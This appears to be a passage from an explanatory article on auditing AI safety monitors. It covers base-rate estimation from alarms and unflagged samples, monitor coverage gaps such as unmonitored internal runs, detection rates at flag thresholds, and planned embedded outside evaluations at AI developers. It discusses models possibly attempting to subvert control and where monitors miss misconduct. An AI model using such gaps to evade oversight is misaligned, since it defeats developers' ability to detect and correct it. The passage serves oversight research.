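This wide range would have little effect on an estimate of the base rate. With a 1% false-positive rate, assuming 77% detection instead of 99.8% raises the estimate by only 30%. The range matters much more for the number of misses, because the monitor would miss about two of model B's 1,000 bad transcripts at one end and 230 at the other. The real figure may also lie outside the range if actual misconduct looks different from the invented kind.

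Labelling the alarms gives a better estimate of the base rate than the formula. Suppose reviewers read all 1,079 of model A's alarms and find that 80 are true. Dividing 80 by the detection rate of 80% gives 100 bad transcripts, and the false-positive rate no longer matters. With the 5% sample of unflagged transcripts, the auditor doesn't need to assume a detection rate either. The estimate is then 80 plus 20 for each bad transcript in the sample, and it falls between 80 and 140 about 98% of the time. A single week's sample gives a poor estimate of model A's detection rate but a good enough estimate of its base rate, because most of the bad transcripts are already among the alarms.

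The formula remains useful when the base rate is fairly high. In Hall and Thompson's case, with 5% false positives and 98% detection, an error of half a percentage point in the false-positive rate would move the estimate by about 0.54 points, which is about a sixth of the true rate if 3.3% of logs are bad. For model A, the error would be more than five times the rate the operator wants to measure. An AI auditor without human checks can therefore estimate the rate of ordinary misconduct, but not of the rare kind that developers fear most.

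### Claims that outside evaluators could test

Outsiders can't carry out any of these audits without access to a developer's transcripts and scores. In September 2026, leading AI developers promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, proposes that evaluators work inside the company and try to verify or falsify specific safety claims.

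Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about models subverting its control:

- training did not reward subversion;
- demanding tests found no tendency towards it;
- models never attempted it during internal use;
- the developer would detect reasoning aimed at subversion.

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, apply the approach to monitors. They propose six claims, beginning with coverage, capability and trust. The developer should be able to show that monitors cover all internal uses of its models, that they would detect a rogue deployment inside the company, and that the monitors themselves can be trusted.

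The coverage claim is about unmonitored runs, which no alarm threshold can affect. In March, less than 0.1% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic was unmonitored, mostly in custom or local setups. Out of 20 million runs, that could still be almost 20,000. An auditor who randomly sampled unflagged transcripts would miss these runs unless they also had a list of them.

To test the capability claim, an evaluator needs the monitor's detection rate on each model at the threshold used for that model. Under a fixed 1% flag rate, for example, the monitor described earlier would meet a 75% detection standard on model A but not on model B.

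Developers often build monitors from their own models, which raises concern about whether the monitors' scores can be trusted. An evaluator could have another company's model rescore part of the reference set and look for systematic differences between the two sets of scores. Hall and Thompson are beginning to study whether AI auditors favor models from the same company.

One confirmed case would disprove the claim that models never attempted subversion, but finding no cases in a sample only sets an upper limit on how often they did. If an evaluator reads 3,000 random runs and finds no attempt, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, which would still allow up to 20,000 attempts in 20 million runs. The evaluator can lower the limit by focusing on runs in which a model had the means to do serious damage.

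OpenAI agreed to a first round of outside assessments in November 2026. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI's plan, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), is for METR to examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run and look for failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed. METR will have access to records of the run and of what the monitors found, so it could estimate how many failures the monitors missed as well as count their alarms.

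Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions.

These terms allow useful disclosure about alarms. A developer may have good reason to keep its thresholds secret, since an attacker could use them. Evaluators could instead publish each model's flag rate, false-positive rate and estimated detection rate, with margins of error and the number of unflagged transcripts they read.
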